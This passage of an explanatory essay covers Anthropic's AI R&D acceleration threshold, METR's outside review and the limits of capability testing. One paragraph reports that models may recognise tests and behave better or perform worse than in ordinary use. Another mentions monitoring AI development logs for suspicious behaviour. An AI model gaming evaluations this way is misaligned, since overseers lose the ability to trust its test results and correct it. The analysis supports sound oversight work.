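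This looks like threshold-hugging in reporting, but the evidence doesn't establish that Anthropic chose the wording to stay below the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed it by July. "Less than a factor of two" was also literally consistent with 1.97, though readers would have drawn a different conclusion from "about two". METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had found that the previous version, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low, and METR then expected Anthropic to revise the public text.

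Zinner reports that on 10 November Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on its general pace of progress and the models it expected to build, not on the performance of its existing models. A day earlier, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had stated that the model did not meet the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the threshold covers expected progress as well as existing models.

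The trigger is more useful because it also covers expected acceleration. The first version of the same filing warned that Anthropic might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened, and a week later the company added that this had happened before. In such cases, a trigger based only on measured progress would apply too late. But outsiders can't check Anthropic's forecast, because the company has not disclosed which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects.

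Four days before the announcement, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the evidence in METR's public report showed the threshold had already been crossed. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. On that view, Anthropic's statement was more overdue than precautionary. The statement still went further than Anthropic's own assessment of its current models required. Anthropic made it while preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave the company a legal reason to disclose risks and perhaps a commercial reason to advertise fast progress.

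Meeting the threshold mostly triggers reporting, monitoring and security work, such as logging all critical AI development and having AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour. It also requires an outside review of any risk report whose public version omits important information. Anthropic commits to delaying development only in certain cases, such as when it has a clear lead. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Anthropic's policy leaves it free to do this whether or not a model has met a threshold.

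### Why capability is hard to verify

A capability test checks directly for a dangerous ability, so it can catch a small model that a compute threshold would miss and clear a large one that is harmless. But two testers can get very different results from the same model.

One reason is the effort that goes into testing. A model that completes a dangerous task in 10 percent of attempts will usually fail if tested once, but it has an 88 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. A user who can recognise a successful attempt could also keep trying, so a single test understates the danger. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques such as taking the best of several answers or letting the model reason step by step. It considered the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models low.

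Companies can allow for such errors with a safety margin. Anthropic's first policy called for tests that would give warning while a model's effective compute was still a factor of six below a dangerous level. The company dropped the figure in 2024 because its methods could not support such predictions with confidence. Tests also become less informative once models pass nearly all of them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report, notes that this had happened to the company's best task-based tests of AI research ability. Anthropic then had to rely more on trends and staff judgement.

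Whether Anthropic had met its threshold depended on how much its progress had sped up and how much of that increase was due to AI, and nobody could measure either precisely. In METR's main analysis, Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, but other reasonable assumptions gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Brinsa. METR subjectively estimated that roughly 80 percent of the increase in October 2026 was due to AI, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus.

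Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI systems may become better at detecting and manipulating tests, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limit of its assessment the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use, or perform worse than it could. This weakens any argument that a model is safe because it behaved well in tests.

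Outside review is limited by the reviewer's access. METR spent about eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff, but neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access and free model use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up.

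There is no public evidence that a company has deliberately tested a model badly to keep it below a threshold. This would be hard to detect, because a low score could come from either a weak test or a weak model. A regulator would have a better chance of detecting it by asking for the complete test records, including how many attempts the testers allowed, and having an independent team repeat a sample of the tests on the same model.
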